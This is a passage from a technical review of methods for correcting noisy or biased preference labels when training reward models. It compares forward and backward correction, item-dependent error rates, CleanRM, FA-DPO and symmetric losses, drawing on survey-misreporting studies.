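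When the assumed error rate is too high for any finite reward gap to fit the labels, forward correction does less damage than backward correction because its pull toward a wider gap fades as the gap grows. With a recorded preference of 72.8% and an assumed rate of 0.3, the average pull at a gap of 6 is 0.074 under backward correction and 0.00014 under forward correction. Training will therefore usually end before the forward-corrected gap grows much further.

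### When correction adds more error than it removes

As the earlier farm-injury figures showed, a correction can make estimates from small samples worse even with the right error rates, because it adds variance. Luan and colleagues applied the error rates from the medical records described earlier to a larger telephone survey of farm households in five Midwestern states, to estimate how sex, age and hours of farm work affect the chance of injury. The sample had 3,687 people, one from each household, and 135 of them had a reported injury in a six-month period.

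Luan and colleagues simulated true injuries from a regression fitted to the survey, then added reporting errors. Every true injury was equally likely to go unreported, but a false report was more likely when a man answered the telephone and for people who worked longer hours. The table gives the results for the coefficient on working hours, whose true value is 0.288. Each sample has 1,000 people and about 37 injuries.

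| Method | Average estimate | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the true outcomes | 0.294 | 0.000 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| No correction | 0.361 | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| Correction with each person's own rates | 0.245 | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| Correction with constant rates | 0.603 | 0.099 | 0.117 | 0.215 |

Correcting with each person's own rates lowered the squared bias by 0.003 but raised the variance by 0.020. With 3,687 people, the mean squared errors were almost equal, at 0.0071 without correction and 0.0074 with it. With 14,748 people, about 540 of them injured, the error was slightly lower with correction, at 0.0051 against 0.0057. Luan and colleagues conclude that in settings like theirs, correction is worthwhile for point estimates only with more than 500 events. They still recommend it for confidence intervals and hypothesis tests.

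Preference data usually reach this point with far fewer labels, because neither label is rare and the uncorrected bias is large. If ε is known to be 0.2, correcting a gap of 2 lowers the mean squared error once there are roughly 45 labels, and correcting a gap of 0.5 does so from about 200. A dataset with tens of thousands of pairs has more than enough to correct the overall scale of the rewards. For a feature that few pairs share, such as a rare topic, the correction could still add more noise than it removes.

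The constant-rate correction did worst because it assumed the same error rate for everyone, while people who worked longer hours had more false reports. Those false reports had already inflated the estimated effect of hours, and the correction inflated it further. More data did not help, since the average estimate was still 0.565 with 3,687 people.

Luan and colleagues also simulated errors in the validation estimates. The corrected 95% confidence intervals still contained the true values in 92% to 97% of simulations, but this test was too mild because they drew a separate error for each person, and such errors largely average out across a sample. A real audit produces one estimate for all pairs, so its error does not average out.

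### A test with food-stamp records

Meyer and Mittag could compare corrections against the truth in real data because they linked survey answers about US food stamps to administrative records of who had received them. In *Errors in Survey Reporting and Imputation and Their Effects on Estimates*, Meyer, Mittag and Goerge found that 23% to 50% of recipient households did not report their food stamps, depending on the survey and state. The errors also varied with household characteristics. In *Correcting for Misreporting of Government Benefits*, Mittag (2016) gives a false-negative rate of 26% and a false-positive rate of 1.2% for New York.

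Meyer and Mittag compared estimators that assume different amounts of knowledge about the errors. Those that assume the errors are unrelated to household characteristics were sensitive to the assumed shape of the probability curve. When the errors were related to those characteristics, these estimators increased the bias in every case examined. Estimators that let the errors depend on household characteristics did well when given an accurate model of misreporting or validation data to fit one. Adding other facts about the errors, such as the overall rate of underreporting, tended to protect an estimator against a wrong error model.

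*Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (Denteh and Nguimkeu, 2025) describes one of the methods that did well, which Bollinger and David proposed in 1997. An analyst first uses the validated households to model who misreports, then uses that model to predict each remaining household's error rates and puts those rates into the likelihood for the main regression. A reward modeller could do the same, using the audited pairs to predict a flip rate for each remaining pair.

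Mittag's results suggest that borrowed rates can also be worth using when errors are this common. He estimated error rates in New York, used them to correct data for the whole country, and compared the resulting geographic distribution of programme spending with official statistics. The correction often shrank the discrepancies by a factor of at least five. Some methods that used no validation data also helped, but less.

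The estimated rates can also be wrong when a developer cleans only part of the data. Denteh and Nguimkeu study surveys that check only one of two possible answers. In Ghana, for example, interviewers asked people who reported having health insurance to show their card, but did not check those who reported having none. Relabelling people who failed the check as uninsured removes the false positives, but an ordinary regression on the corrected data can still be as biased as before, and some estimated effects can have the wrong sign.

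The same thing can happen with good/bad labels. In the earlier table of 1,000 answers, 620 are marked good, 80 of them wrongly. If a reviewer rechecks all 620 and relabels those 80 as bad, 540 good marks remain. ν then falls from 0.20 to 0, while μ stays at 0.10. Using the new rates gives the correct share of good answers, 0.54/0.90 = 60%. A developer who kept the old rates would get (0.54 − 0.20)/0.70 = 49%.

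### Carrying the uncertainty into the rewards

Averaging the probability of each label over the plausible flip rates does not account for uncertainty about the rate. The probability of a single label is ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ), which is linear in ε, so its average equals its value at the average rate. With an audit centred on 0.2, the result is ordinary forward correction with ε̂ = 0.2. The uncertainty matters because one unknown rate applies to all the pairs, so a method has to vary the rate for the whole dataset at once.

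The joint likelihood described earlier accounts for uncertainty about the flip rate ε by treating ε as one more parameter and including the audited labels. In an ordinary regression, the standard errors of the coefficients then reflect that uncertainty. Training a neural network does not produce such standard errors, and a network that has memorised its training labels drives the fitted ε to zero. A developer who wants to learn ε during training should therefore update it on held-out pairs.

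The Bayesian sampler of Paulino and colleagues, described earlier, could take its prior for the flip rate from the audit. Updating a flat prior with the audit's 80 reversals in 400 pairs gives a beta distribution with parameters 81 and 321. Sampling every parameter of a large language model is impractical, but a developer could freeze the rest of the network and sample only the weights of the final layer, which turns the network's features into a score.

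Luan and colleagues suggest multiple imputation. For preference pairs, the developer would draw a flip rate from the audit's distribution, fit a corrected model with it, and use that model's probabilities to draw a true label for every pair. The developer would then fit an ordinary model to the drawn labels and repeat all these steps perhaps ten times. The spread between the resulting sets of rewards, added to the usual sampling variance, measures the total uncertainty. For a large reward model, each repetition could require two full training runs, and the network could memorise the randomly drawn labels.

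Mittag's correction uses a related idea to let researchers correct survey data without seeing the confidential linked records. Someone with access to those records estimates the distribution of the true value given the survey answer and other characteristics, and publishes only that distribution. Other researchers then combine it with the public survey. The publisher of a preference dataset could likewise release an error model without releasing the audited conversations.

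The simplest option is to refit the model with a range of plausible error rates. Wang, Hubbard and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing robustness of hazard ratio estimates to outcome misclassification*, did this in a study of blood glucose and Alzheimer's disease. Only an autopsy can confirm the disease's effects on the brain, and just 148 of the 1,955 participants had one. The researchers varied the sensitivity of the clinical diagnosis at each visit from 0.3 to 0.5 and its specificity from 0.97 to 0.99, and re-estimated the association each time. In most scenarios, the uncorrected estimate was closer to no effect than the corrected one, and its confidence interval was much too narrow.

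For a large reward model, a grid of error rates is the most practical choice. Training at 0.16, 0.20 and 0.24 takes three runs, and refitting only the final layer makes it practical to try dozens of rates. A developer who already trains several reward models with different random seeds can give each one its own draw of ε without extra runs. If the models nearly always rank the same draft first, the uncertainty about ε hardly matters for choosing drafts, but it can still matter for policy training, which depends on the size of the rewards. A developer who can train only one model may prefer a rate slightly below the audit's estimate, accepting somewhat smaller reward gaps to keep them from growing without limit.

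### Tuning the rate on held-out labels

Many developers tune the flip rate as they would the learning rate, by training with several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out pairs. If the held-out labels contain the same errors as the training labels, which value they keep depends on how they measure success.

The ordinary loss on noisy held-out labels is lower without correction, because an uncorrected model predicts the raters' errors along with their preferences. With a true gap of 2 and ε = 0.2, a model that fits the correct gap has an average loss of 0.67, while the uncorrected model, which fits a gap of 0.99, has a loss of 0.58.

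Converting the predictions with each model's own assumed rate removes this bias, but the models' losses are then nearly equal. For a single pair, every rate up to 0.27 can reproduce the recorded preference of 72.8%, so all of these rates give a held-out loss of 0.58. Distinguishing the rates requires comparisons between several pairs. For answers A, B and C, the average loss is lowest at the true rate of 0.2, but it is only 0.0023 higher at 0.1 and 0.0015 higher at 0.25. Distinguishing 0.1 from 0.2 would take about 3,500 held-out comparisons, even if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

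Using a backward-corrected validation loss to choose the flip rate is circular. The developer has to assume a flip rate for the validation labels to compute that loss, and the model trained with the same rate will tend to have the lowest loss.

Accuracy on noisy labels ranks models correctly on average if the error rate is constant and the errors are unrelated to the models' mistakes. But accuracy depends only on which answer a model scores higher, and changing the estimated error rate ε̂ may hardly affect that. Label errors also multiply the expected difference in accuracy between two models by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the true error rate. Suppose two models disagree on 10% of pairs and their true accuracies differ by 2 percentage points. With ε = 0.2, the expected difference on noisy labels is 1.2 points, and it takes about 2,800 held-out pairs for this to reach two standard errors, compared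 with 1,000 with clean labels.

Researchers often flip training labels themselves, then tune the assumed flip rate against the original labels, which they treat as clean but which may also contain errors. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels on 8,000 held-out pairs described as clean, though some of those disagreements must be close calls or the reward model's own mistakes. If 10% of the original labels are wrong and a researcher flips another 20% at random, the total flip rate is 26%. Tuning against the original labels would select a rate near 20%, because the two sets of labels differ on about 20% of pairs. A true reward gap of 2 would then come out as 1.42.

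Trusted labels avoid these problems. The developer can use the audited pairs both to estimate ε, by counting the reversals, and to test whether the corrected gaps are the right size, by computing the ordinary loss on the reviewer's choices. If 400 audited pairs all have a true gap of 2, the gap estimated from the reversal count has a standard error of 0.24, compared with 0.15 for a gap fitted directly to the reviewer's choices. If the true gap is 0.5, the reversal count is more precise, with a standard error of 0.03 compared with 0.10. The developer can therefore use the estimated flip rate to correct small gaps and the trusted labels to check large ones.

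## Error rates that change from item to item

A constant flip rate means that raters are equally likely to mislabel any pair. Raters also make predictable mistakes, such as favouring longer answers, and correcting these as if they were random can strengthen the bias.

### How a constant rate can strengthen a bias

Suppose the flip rate is 0.05 when the better answer is longer and 0.35 when it is shorter. If both cases are equally common, a random audit would find the average rate, 0.2. For a true gap of 2, raters record a preference for the better answer 84% of the time in the first case and 61% in the second, so the uncorrected gaps are 1.68 and 0.47. Correcting every pair with ε = 0.2 raises the smaller gap only to 0.80 but sends the larger one to infinity, because 84% exceeds the 80% maximum that this flip rate allows.

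To see how this affects a reward model, suppose it scores each answer as a multiple of the answer's true reward, plus a bonus if the answer is the longer of the two. The bonus widens the score gap when the better answer is longer and narrows it when the better answer is shorter. The last column shows how much higher a shorter answer's true reward must be before the model ranks it first.

| Assumed flip rate | Gap if the better answer is longer | Gap if it is shorter | Length bonus | Lead a shorter answer needs |
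|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 2.56 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| 0.15 | 4.56 | 0.68 | 1.94 | 1.48 |
| 0.20 | no limit | 0.80 | no limit | approaches 2 |

The correction, which assumes a constant error rate, gives length more weight relative to quality, so it harms even a developer who only wants to rank drafts. Corrections of this kind also increased the bias in Meyer and Mittag's food-stamp data.

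Some variation in the error rate is less harmful. If the rate is 0.05 for casual questions and 0.35 for medical ones, the fitted gaps are again 1.68 and 0.47, but they now belong to different prompts, so the scale of the rewards differs between prompts while the order of the answers to each prompt can stay correct. If the rate varies in a way that nothing in the text predicts, a constant correction is exactly right, because the recorded preference is linear in ε and only the average matters. The harmful errors are those that depend on a feature of the answers that the model can reward.

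*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias in AI judges as their accuracy when the better answer is longer minus their accuracy when it is shorter. For pairs with a definite answer, the raters in the example would score 0.95 − 0.65 = 0.30. The paper also studies a related bias towards answers that seem more informative. Its judges were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. An average error rate therefore depends on the mix of pairs as well as on the judge.

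*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) says that a constant matrix of error rates has worked in practice even where errors may vary from item to item. The results of Pan and colleagues partly support this. They simulated item-dependent errors on three datasets, and forward correction with a constant matrix did slightly better than no correction on all three.

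### Why noisy labels can't reveal item rates

A developer who suspects that error rates vary can't simply estimate them separately for each item. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example with good/bad labels. Suppose an answer is marked good 70% of the time. It could be certainly good, with raters who err 30% of the time. It could also have a 70% chance of being good, with raters who mark good answers bad 10% of the time (μ = 0.10) and bad answers good 23.3% of the time (ν = 0.233), since 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.233 × 0.3 is also 0.70. Constant rates avoid this problem because thousands of items share the same two unknowns, whereas item-specific rates add new unknowns with every item.

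Liu and colleagues prove that three independent labels per item are necessary and sufficient in general. Each item has three unknowns (p, μ and ν), and three labels give three probabilities, which are the chances that one, two or all three labels are good. In the example, all three raters mark the answer good 34% of the time under the first explanation and 51% under the second. A developer would have to pool many similar items to estimate such a chance, because each item has only one set of three labels.

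The theorem also assumes that each item has a single true label, which all three raters are trying to judge. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, each rater's true preference is a separate random draw. All three raters would then give the good mark 34% of the time under both explanations, and even from a thousand labels we could estimate only the 70% rate. Repeated ratings can therefore identify each item's error rate for questions of fact, but not for close calls.

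Other researchers make extra assumptions instead of collecting more labels. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume that similar items have similar transition matrices, because people tend to mislabel similar-looking images in similar ways. In *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024) treat items that don't fit a single shared matrix as outliers and use several annotators to identify the model.

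Some theorists conclude that a learner who can't know the error rates should ignore them. *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss* (2024) proves that when errors depend on the item, training as if the labels had no errors is nearly the best possible strategy in the worst case. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, reach a similar conclusion for two classes. Both results concern classification, which for a preference pair means choosing the better answer, and they don't guarantee correct reward gaps. They also describe the worst case over many kinds of error, so a developer who knows something about the errors, such as raters' preference for longer answers, may be able to do better.

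### Error rates as regressions

Biostatisticians use what they know by letting the error rates depend on measured characteristics. In the COMBO method of Hochstedler Webb and Wells, one logistic regression predicts the true label and two more predict the recorded label, one for truly good items and one for truly bad items. For a characteristic z, such as length, the error rates become

1 − μ(z) = σ(a₀ + a₁z) and ν(z) = σ(b₀ + b₁z).

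The fitting algorithm works like the expectation–maximization version of forward correction, but each round refits all three regressions.

This replaces two unknowns per item with four for the whole dataset, but it requires that the error rates follow the logistic form, that the characteristics not duplicate one another, and that sensitivity and specificity sum to more than 1 on average. Hochstedler Webb and Wells also assume that the analyst measures the characteristics without error. An answer's length can be measured that way, but a model's estimate of how confident or flattering the answer sounds will contain errors.

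For preference pairs, the developer can put the longer answer first and give the two labels separate error rates. Suppose raters err 5% of the time when they truly prefer the longer answer and 35% of the time when they truly prefer the shorter one. The chance of a recorded preference for the longer answer is then 0.35 + 0.60 × σ(Δ), where Δ is its true lead. This is the central equation with μ = 0.05 and ν = 0.35, and forward correction with these two rates removes the bias. (Here the error depends on each rater's true preference. In the opening example, it depended on which answer had the higher reward. The uncorrected gaps for a true gap of 2 are now 1.98 and 0.32.)

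An audit can supply the two rates if the developer thinks to split it by length. With 400 random pairs that have definite answers, and the longer response better in half of them, the standard errors are 0.015 and 0.034, small enough to make a difference of 0.30 obvious.

Without an audit, the method has to distinguish rating errors from a real preference for length. Raters with these error rates choose the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time, and so do raters who never err but value length at 0.62 points. The two groups differ most on easy pairs. When the shorter answer is better by 6 points, the first group chooses the longer one 35% of the time and the second group 0.5% of the time. A dataset with few such pairs contains little evidence about which group produced it.

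Some of the raters' preference for longer answers may be legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences should be independent of length, since thorough answers with supporting evidence tend to be long and some users ask for detail. A correction that removed every association with length would also remove any legitimate preference for longer answers.

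Hochstedler Webb and Wells's own results show that these estimates can be unreliable. In the simulation described earlier, the algorithm with a 5% bias in the main coefficient was off by more than 30% in its estimate of how specificity varied with a characteristic. Specificity can be estimated only from people who truly lack the condition, and only about 350 of the 1,000 people did.

Their application to a US health survey raises similar doubts. Of 12,731 people, 640 reported having had a heart attack. Hochstedler Webb and Wells let the error rates depend on age and gender and estimated a sensitivity of 76% for men and 59% for women, with specificities of 94% and 97%. They note that this fits earlier research on missed heart attacks in women. But the Bayesian version of the same model found no clear gender difference in sensitivity. The estimates also imply more reported heart attacks than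 the survey recorded. With the estimated true prevalence of 5% in each group, 9% of men and 6% of women would report one, but only 5% of the whole sample did.

### CleanRM: calibrating item rates to a clean sample

Pan and colleagues use a small set of trusted labels to estimate item rates for good/bad labels. Their method, CleanRM, has two stages.

In the first stage, a small network on top of a language model reads each prompt and answer and outputs two estimated rates, μ̂ and ν̂. The method codes a good mark as 1 and a bad mark as 0, then inverts the central equation to get a "recovered" label:

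(recorded label − ν̂) / (1 − μ̂ − ν̂).

If a rater has a 0.10 chance of marking a good answer bad and a 0.20 chance of marking a bad answer good, the correction changes a good mark from 1 to 1.14 and a bad mark from 0 to −0.29. Neither value is a possible label, but the corrected marks average 1 for truly good answers and 0 for truly bad ones.

The network learns its error rates by comparing the recovered labels with the clean sample. Optimal transport matches one set of items to another so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Here the mismatch between a noisy item and a clean one is the difference between their labels plus the distance between their texts in the language model's internal representation. Training adjusts the estimated rates to lower the total mismatch. Without the text distance, the method could match the overall share of good labels while pairing unrelated answers.

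The second stage keeps the network's rates fixed and trains the reward model with the backward-corrected loss, using each answer's own μ̂ and ν̂. This is the same as replacing the recorded label with the recovered one in the ordinary log loss.

The first stage has a theoretical weakness. If the estimated rates are non-negative and sum to less than 1, every good mark becomes a recovered label of at least 1 and every bad mark becomes one of at most 0. Higher rates never bring a recovered label closer to either possible clean label, so if the loss were the squared difference between recovered and clean labels, the network could minimise it by setting every rate to zero. Pan and colleagues rescale the losses within each batch, which changes what minimises the loss but does not obviously favour the true rates. Their proof that the estimates converge uses the average recovered label for truly good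 and truly bad answers, but the algorithm uses individual labels. The proof also assumes that the clean sample has both good and bad answers close to every item. Experiments are therefore the main way to tell whether the method works.

Pan and colleagues tested it on HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, turning each dataset's numerical ratings into good/bad labels. They set aside 5% of the training labels as the clean sample (about 1,800 answers for HelpSteer) and corrupted the rest. To make the error rate vary between answers, they trained a reward model on the original labels and used its predictions to set each answer's flip probabilities. The table shows R² on clean test labels, where 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average label, and a negative value means worse than that.

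| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One global rate, backward loss | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Item rates, forward loss | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Item rates, backward loss (CleanRM) | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

TrainRef, the best of the 20 competing methods, also used the clean sample and reached 0.291, 0.470 and 0.771. With four other language models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, CleanRM beat TrainRef on PKU-SafeRLHF by 0.010 to 0.017.

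The comparison with one global rate overstates the value of item rates, because the global version also forces the two error rates, μ and ν, to be equal. The reported errors imply that about 90% of HelpSteer labels belong to one class. Equal error rates of 0.2 would lower that class's recorded share to 74%, and a model that always predicted 74% would have an R² of −0.28. Much of the uncorrected model's failure may therefore come from a shift in the average label, which two constant rates could correct. A fairer comparison is with Gold Loss Correction, a 2018 method that estimates a constant matrix of error rates from clean items and applies forward correction. Item rates still appear to help, at least with these simulated errors, since they reached an R² of 0.232 on HelpSteer with the forward loss, compared with 0.076 for Gold Loss Correction.

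The simulation favours CleanRM, however. A reward model's predictions determined the flip probabilities, so another network reading the same text could plausibly learn them. Human errors may depend on things the text doesn't show, such as fatigue, or on falsehoods that the language model doesn't detect either. The clean labels were also the original labels, which in UltraFeedback came from GPT-4, so any mistake that GPT-4 made consistently counted as correct in both the clean sample and the test.

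Pan and colleagues then used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two language models with reinforcement learning for 20 steps. An AI judge measured how often the language models responded safely to prompts designed to elicit harmful content.

| Language model | Benchmark | No correction | TrainRef | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| | FFT | 0.287 | 0.443 | 0.515 |
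| | DAN | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 0.522 | 0.667 | 0.696 |
| | FFT | 0.399 | 0.559 | 0.582 |
| | DAN | 0.463 | 0.540 | 0.575 |

The gains over no correction are large, but the judge counted every refusal as safe, so a model that refused all requests would have scored 1. Pan and colleagues did not repeat this test with a global rate or the forward loss, so the test doesn't show how much the item rates contributed to the gains.

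### Did the sigmoid bias forward correction?

Forward correction did worse than backward correction on all three datasets in Pan and colleagues' ablation, but better in almost every test by Wang and colleagues. Pan and colleagues explain that forward correction is only consistent, meaning that it reaches the right answer with unlimited data, and that it "biases the model through the sigmoid nonlinearity" (the logistic function σ).

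The earlier argument that forward correction recovers the true scores also holds when each answer has its own error rates, as long as those rates are accurate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves the equivalent result for preference pairs with a separate flip rate for each pair.

Forward and backward correction can both be biased in finite samples. The theorem that Pan and colleagues cite applies to the loss of a fixed model, not to the scores of a model that training selected for its low loss on a particular sample.

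Inaccurate rates are a more likely explanation for forward correction's worse results. CleanRM's first stage trains its network to produce good recovered labels, which the backward loss uses. Even if μ̂ and ν̂ are both wrong, they can help the backward loss by giving useful recovered labels. The forward loss uses the same two rates in a different formula, so it may not benefit. Forward correction can also discount correct labels that contradict the model's current predictions, and wrong rates could make this worse. Because Pan and colleagues simulated the errors, they could separate these explanations by running both losses with the true rates. If forward correction then caught up, the inaccurate estimates would be the cause.

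### FA-DPO: predicting flips from features of the pair

Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each preference pair without a clean sample. Their method, Flipping-Aware Direct Preference Optimization (FA-DPO), uses these rates in the forward-corrected loss.

A logistic regression predicts this rate from each answer's length, its perplexity (how improbable the text is under the language model), and the implicit reward that DPO assigns to it. These features were chosen because long answers may tire raters, improbable text may be hard to read, and pairs with similar rewards may be harder to judge. For each feature, the regression uses the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them.

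Training alternates between the flip regression and the language model. As in Crowd-BT, a flip rate of 0.5 cancels a label's effect and a higher rate reverses it. Training has to start with the flip regression. On one dataset with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 77% to 85% without this warm-up and 97% to 99% with it. Xu and colleagues prove that the regression converges quickly to the best flip rates, but only if the language model's preferences are already correct.

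The FA-DPO experiments used a random flip model built from the same kinds of features and reversed every pair whose predicted flip probability exceeded 0.8. In most of them, FA-DPO could use only the length features, so its error model was deliberately incomplete. The table shows accuracy on clean test pairs, with robust DPO (the backward loss with a constant rate) for comparison.

| Model and data | Flipped | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
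|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2 | 70.1 | 73.1 |
| | 20% | 58.6 | 61.7 | 69.8 |
| | 40% | 51.9 | 47.7 | 70.8 |
| Pythia-1B, HH_Golden | 0% | 98.9 | 96.8 | 99.6 |
| | 20% | 83.5 | 87.8 | 98.1 |
| | 40% | 58.6 | 56.8 | 98.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20% | 73.9 | 74.0 | 78.8 |
| | 40% | 65.0 | 64.0 | 78.9 |

The constant correction helped when 20% of labels were flipped but did slightly worse than plain DPO at 40%. FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy, which would be impossible with random errors. If 40% of labels flip at random, each one carries only about 4% of the information in a clean label when the gap is near zero. In this experiment, the features determined exactly which pairs were reversed, so once the regression finds those pairs, it can flip their labels back without losing information. The experiment shows that a model can undo highly predictable errors,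 but real errors are unlikely to be this predictable.

The runs without added flips better indicate how the methods perform on ordinary data. In those runs on UltraFeedback, FA-DPO was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than DPO, but the two trained models beat the starting model's responses about equally often (66.9% and 67.0% of the time).

FA-DPO also can't correct the length bias in the opening example. Xu and colleagues chose features that stay the same when the two answers swap places, so the regression uses how much the lengths differ but not which answer is longer. For a given pair of lengths, it estimates the same flip rate whether the longer or the shorter answer is better. This amounts to the constant correction that made the bias worse. Putting the longer answer first and allowing one error rate when it is better and another when it is worse would solve this, but the method would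 then need trusted labels or many easy pairs to distinguish a bias towards length from a real preference for detail.

A flip rate that rises as the reward gap Δ shrinks may also count the same disagreement twice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that preference errors vary from item to item because complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement, but σ(Δ) already predicts more disagreement on close pairs.

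### Errors that all raters share

The methods above need something that reveals the error, such as a clean sample or a pattern that the rest of the data contradicts. If all the raters and the reviewer share a bias, both may be missing.

Suppose the reviewer in an audit has the same length bias as the raters, with error rates of 0.05 and 0.35, and every pair has a definite answer. Even if their mistakes on each pair are otherwise independent, the audit misses the bias. The reviewer and the rater disagree on 27.5% of pairs, but one always chooses the longer answer and the other the shorter, so these pairs don't show a preference for either length. When they agree, they choose the longer answer 71% of the time, which could also happen if longer answers really were better more often. A larger audit would only estimate these percentages more precisely, and estimating a separate error rate for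 each rater wouldn't help, because every rater has the same bias.

*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer, and that preference was negatively associated with the qualities most important for safety. Scoring the answers against a rubric with separate criteria for accuracy and harmlessness revealed this bias, which a second round of preference judgements might have repeated.

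Another way to find shared errors is to create answers of known quality. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers instructed an AI model to write legal documents at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers compared them. The lawyers chose the document with the higher intended quality 67% of the time. When the researchers pooled the judgements on each task, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order. Most individual errors therefore cancelled out, which would not have happened if the lawyers had shared a strong bias against quality. However, if the better documents were also longer, the comparison could miss a shared preference for length. To test for that preference, the developer needs pairs in which the better answer is deliberately shorter.

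A developer can also search existing data for a suspected bias. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how much each training label affects a reward model's performance on a small set of examples chosen to favour concise answers. The researchers selected the 100 labels in Anthropic's dialogue data that appeared most affected by length bias and had people judge those pairs again without seeing the original labels. The new judges disagreed with 47 of the labels, agreed with 38 and called 15 pairs ties. In many of the pairs, the originally preferred answer contained factual errors and the rejected one was more accurate.

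The researchers selected labels that already looked wrong, so the 47% is not a flip rate. Some of the new judges had co-written the paper. The search succeeded because the researchers suspected a bias towards length and collected examples to expose it. A bias that nobody suspects would remain in both the labels and the audit, and the correction would restore the raters' shared mistake at full strength.

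## Methods that do not need a known error rate

An audit to estimate the error rate costs money and misses any bias that the reviewer shares with the raters. Some training methods don't need an error rate, so a correction that relies on an audit is worthwhile only if it outperforms them. Some of these methods use a loss that has the same minimiser at every flip rate, some use the model's own scores to decide which labels to trust, and others leave out answers whose labels differ from those of similar answers.

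### Symmetric losses

A loss ℓ is symmetric if its values at a reward gap and at the opposite gap always add up to the same constant K:

ℓ(Δ) + ℓ(−Δ) = K.

If raters reverse a share ε of labels, the average loss becomes

(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ) = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(Δ) + εK.

The errors rescale the loss and add a constant, so the same scores minimise it at every error rate ε below one half. This holds even for a model that can't fit every pair, because the errors change the total loss over the dataset in the same way.

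Nishimori and colleagues use this property for both reward models and DPO. Their examples include the sigmoid loss, σ(−Δ), and the "unhinged" loss, 1 − Δ. As the assumed flip rate approaches one half, the forward-corrected loss described earlier takes the shape of the sigmoid loss, and the backward-corrected loss takes the shape of the unhinged loss.

The sigmoid loss does not recover the size of the reward gaps. If 55% of careful raters prefer A, the average loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, and the same happens if 95% prefer A, so in both cases the loss is lowest at an infinite gap. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the minimiser still ranks the answers correctly, but they assume that the data cover every possible pair. In the earlier example with four answers, raters compared only A with C, B with C, and D with B. The sigmoid loss widens all three gaps without limit and leaves the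 order of A and D undetermined, whereas forward correction recovers that order from the sizes of the gaps.

The guarantee also holds only if the flip rate is constant. In the earlier example of length bias, with flip rates of 0.05 and 0.35, the factor 1 − 2ε is 0.9 when the better answer is longer and 0.3 when it is shorter, so training gives three times as much weight to pairs where the longer answer is better. Similarly, for good/bad labels with μ = 0.10 and ν = 0.20, the factors are 0.8 for good answers and 0.6 for bad ones. This lowers the threshold for a positive score from a 50% chance of being good to 43%, the same shift as with the ordinary loss.

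In one experiment, Nishimori and colleagues trained networks for 100 passes on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit usually preferred. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy on clean pairs was 58% with the ordinary loss, 62% with the unhinged loss and 69% with the sigmoid loss. With no flips, it was 90%, 78% and 91% respectively, so symmetry alone doesn't explain the gains. Like forward correction, the sigmoid loss also has only a small gradient for labels that strongly contradict the scores.

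They then trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. With 40% of the labels flipped, the win rate was 55.5% for DPO, 55.2% for robust DPO given the true flip rate, and 60.7% for the sigmoid loss. With no added flips, the sigmoid loss was already 3 points ahead of DPO, so about half of its advantage did not come from handling the added flips better.

### Trusting the model's own margins

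Other methods compare each label with the scores of the reward model being trained. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated robots that learn from comparisons of their behaviour. It keeps a label if the label's loss is below one threshold, reverses it if the loss is above a higher threshold, and drops it if the loss is in between.

The lower threshold assumes that the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct preference a probability of at least e^(−ρ) and its reverse at most 1 − e^(−ρ), so a reversed label has a loss of at least −log(1 − e^(−ρ)). For ρ = 0.1 this is 2.35, far above the loss on any correct label. The gap disappears at ρ = 0.69, which is the loss on any label when two answers are equally good. RIME adds some tolerance that shrinks during training, but the argument still requires every comparison to have a clear answer.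 The simulated raters met that condition because, before the random flips, they always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. RIME outperformed earlier methods on six tasks with these simulated raters.

*PLC-DPO* (posterior label correction) divides each pair's weight between three possibilities: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the pair is a tie. The corresponding losses respectively widen the pair's DPO reward gap in the recorded direction, widen it in the opposite direction, and shrink it towards zero. The weights depend on the pair's standardised margin, which is its reward gap minus the running average gap, divided by the running standard deviation.

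Subtracting the average gap can lead the method to favour "reversed" even when the model agrees with the label. For example, if the average gap is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a gap of 1 has a standardised margin of −1. With equal starting weights and the main preset, the method puts 91% of the weight on "reversed" for that pair.

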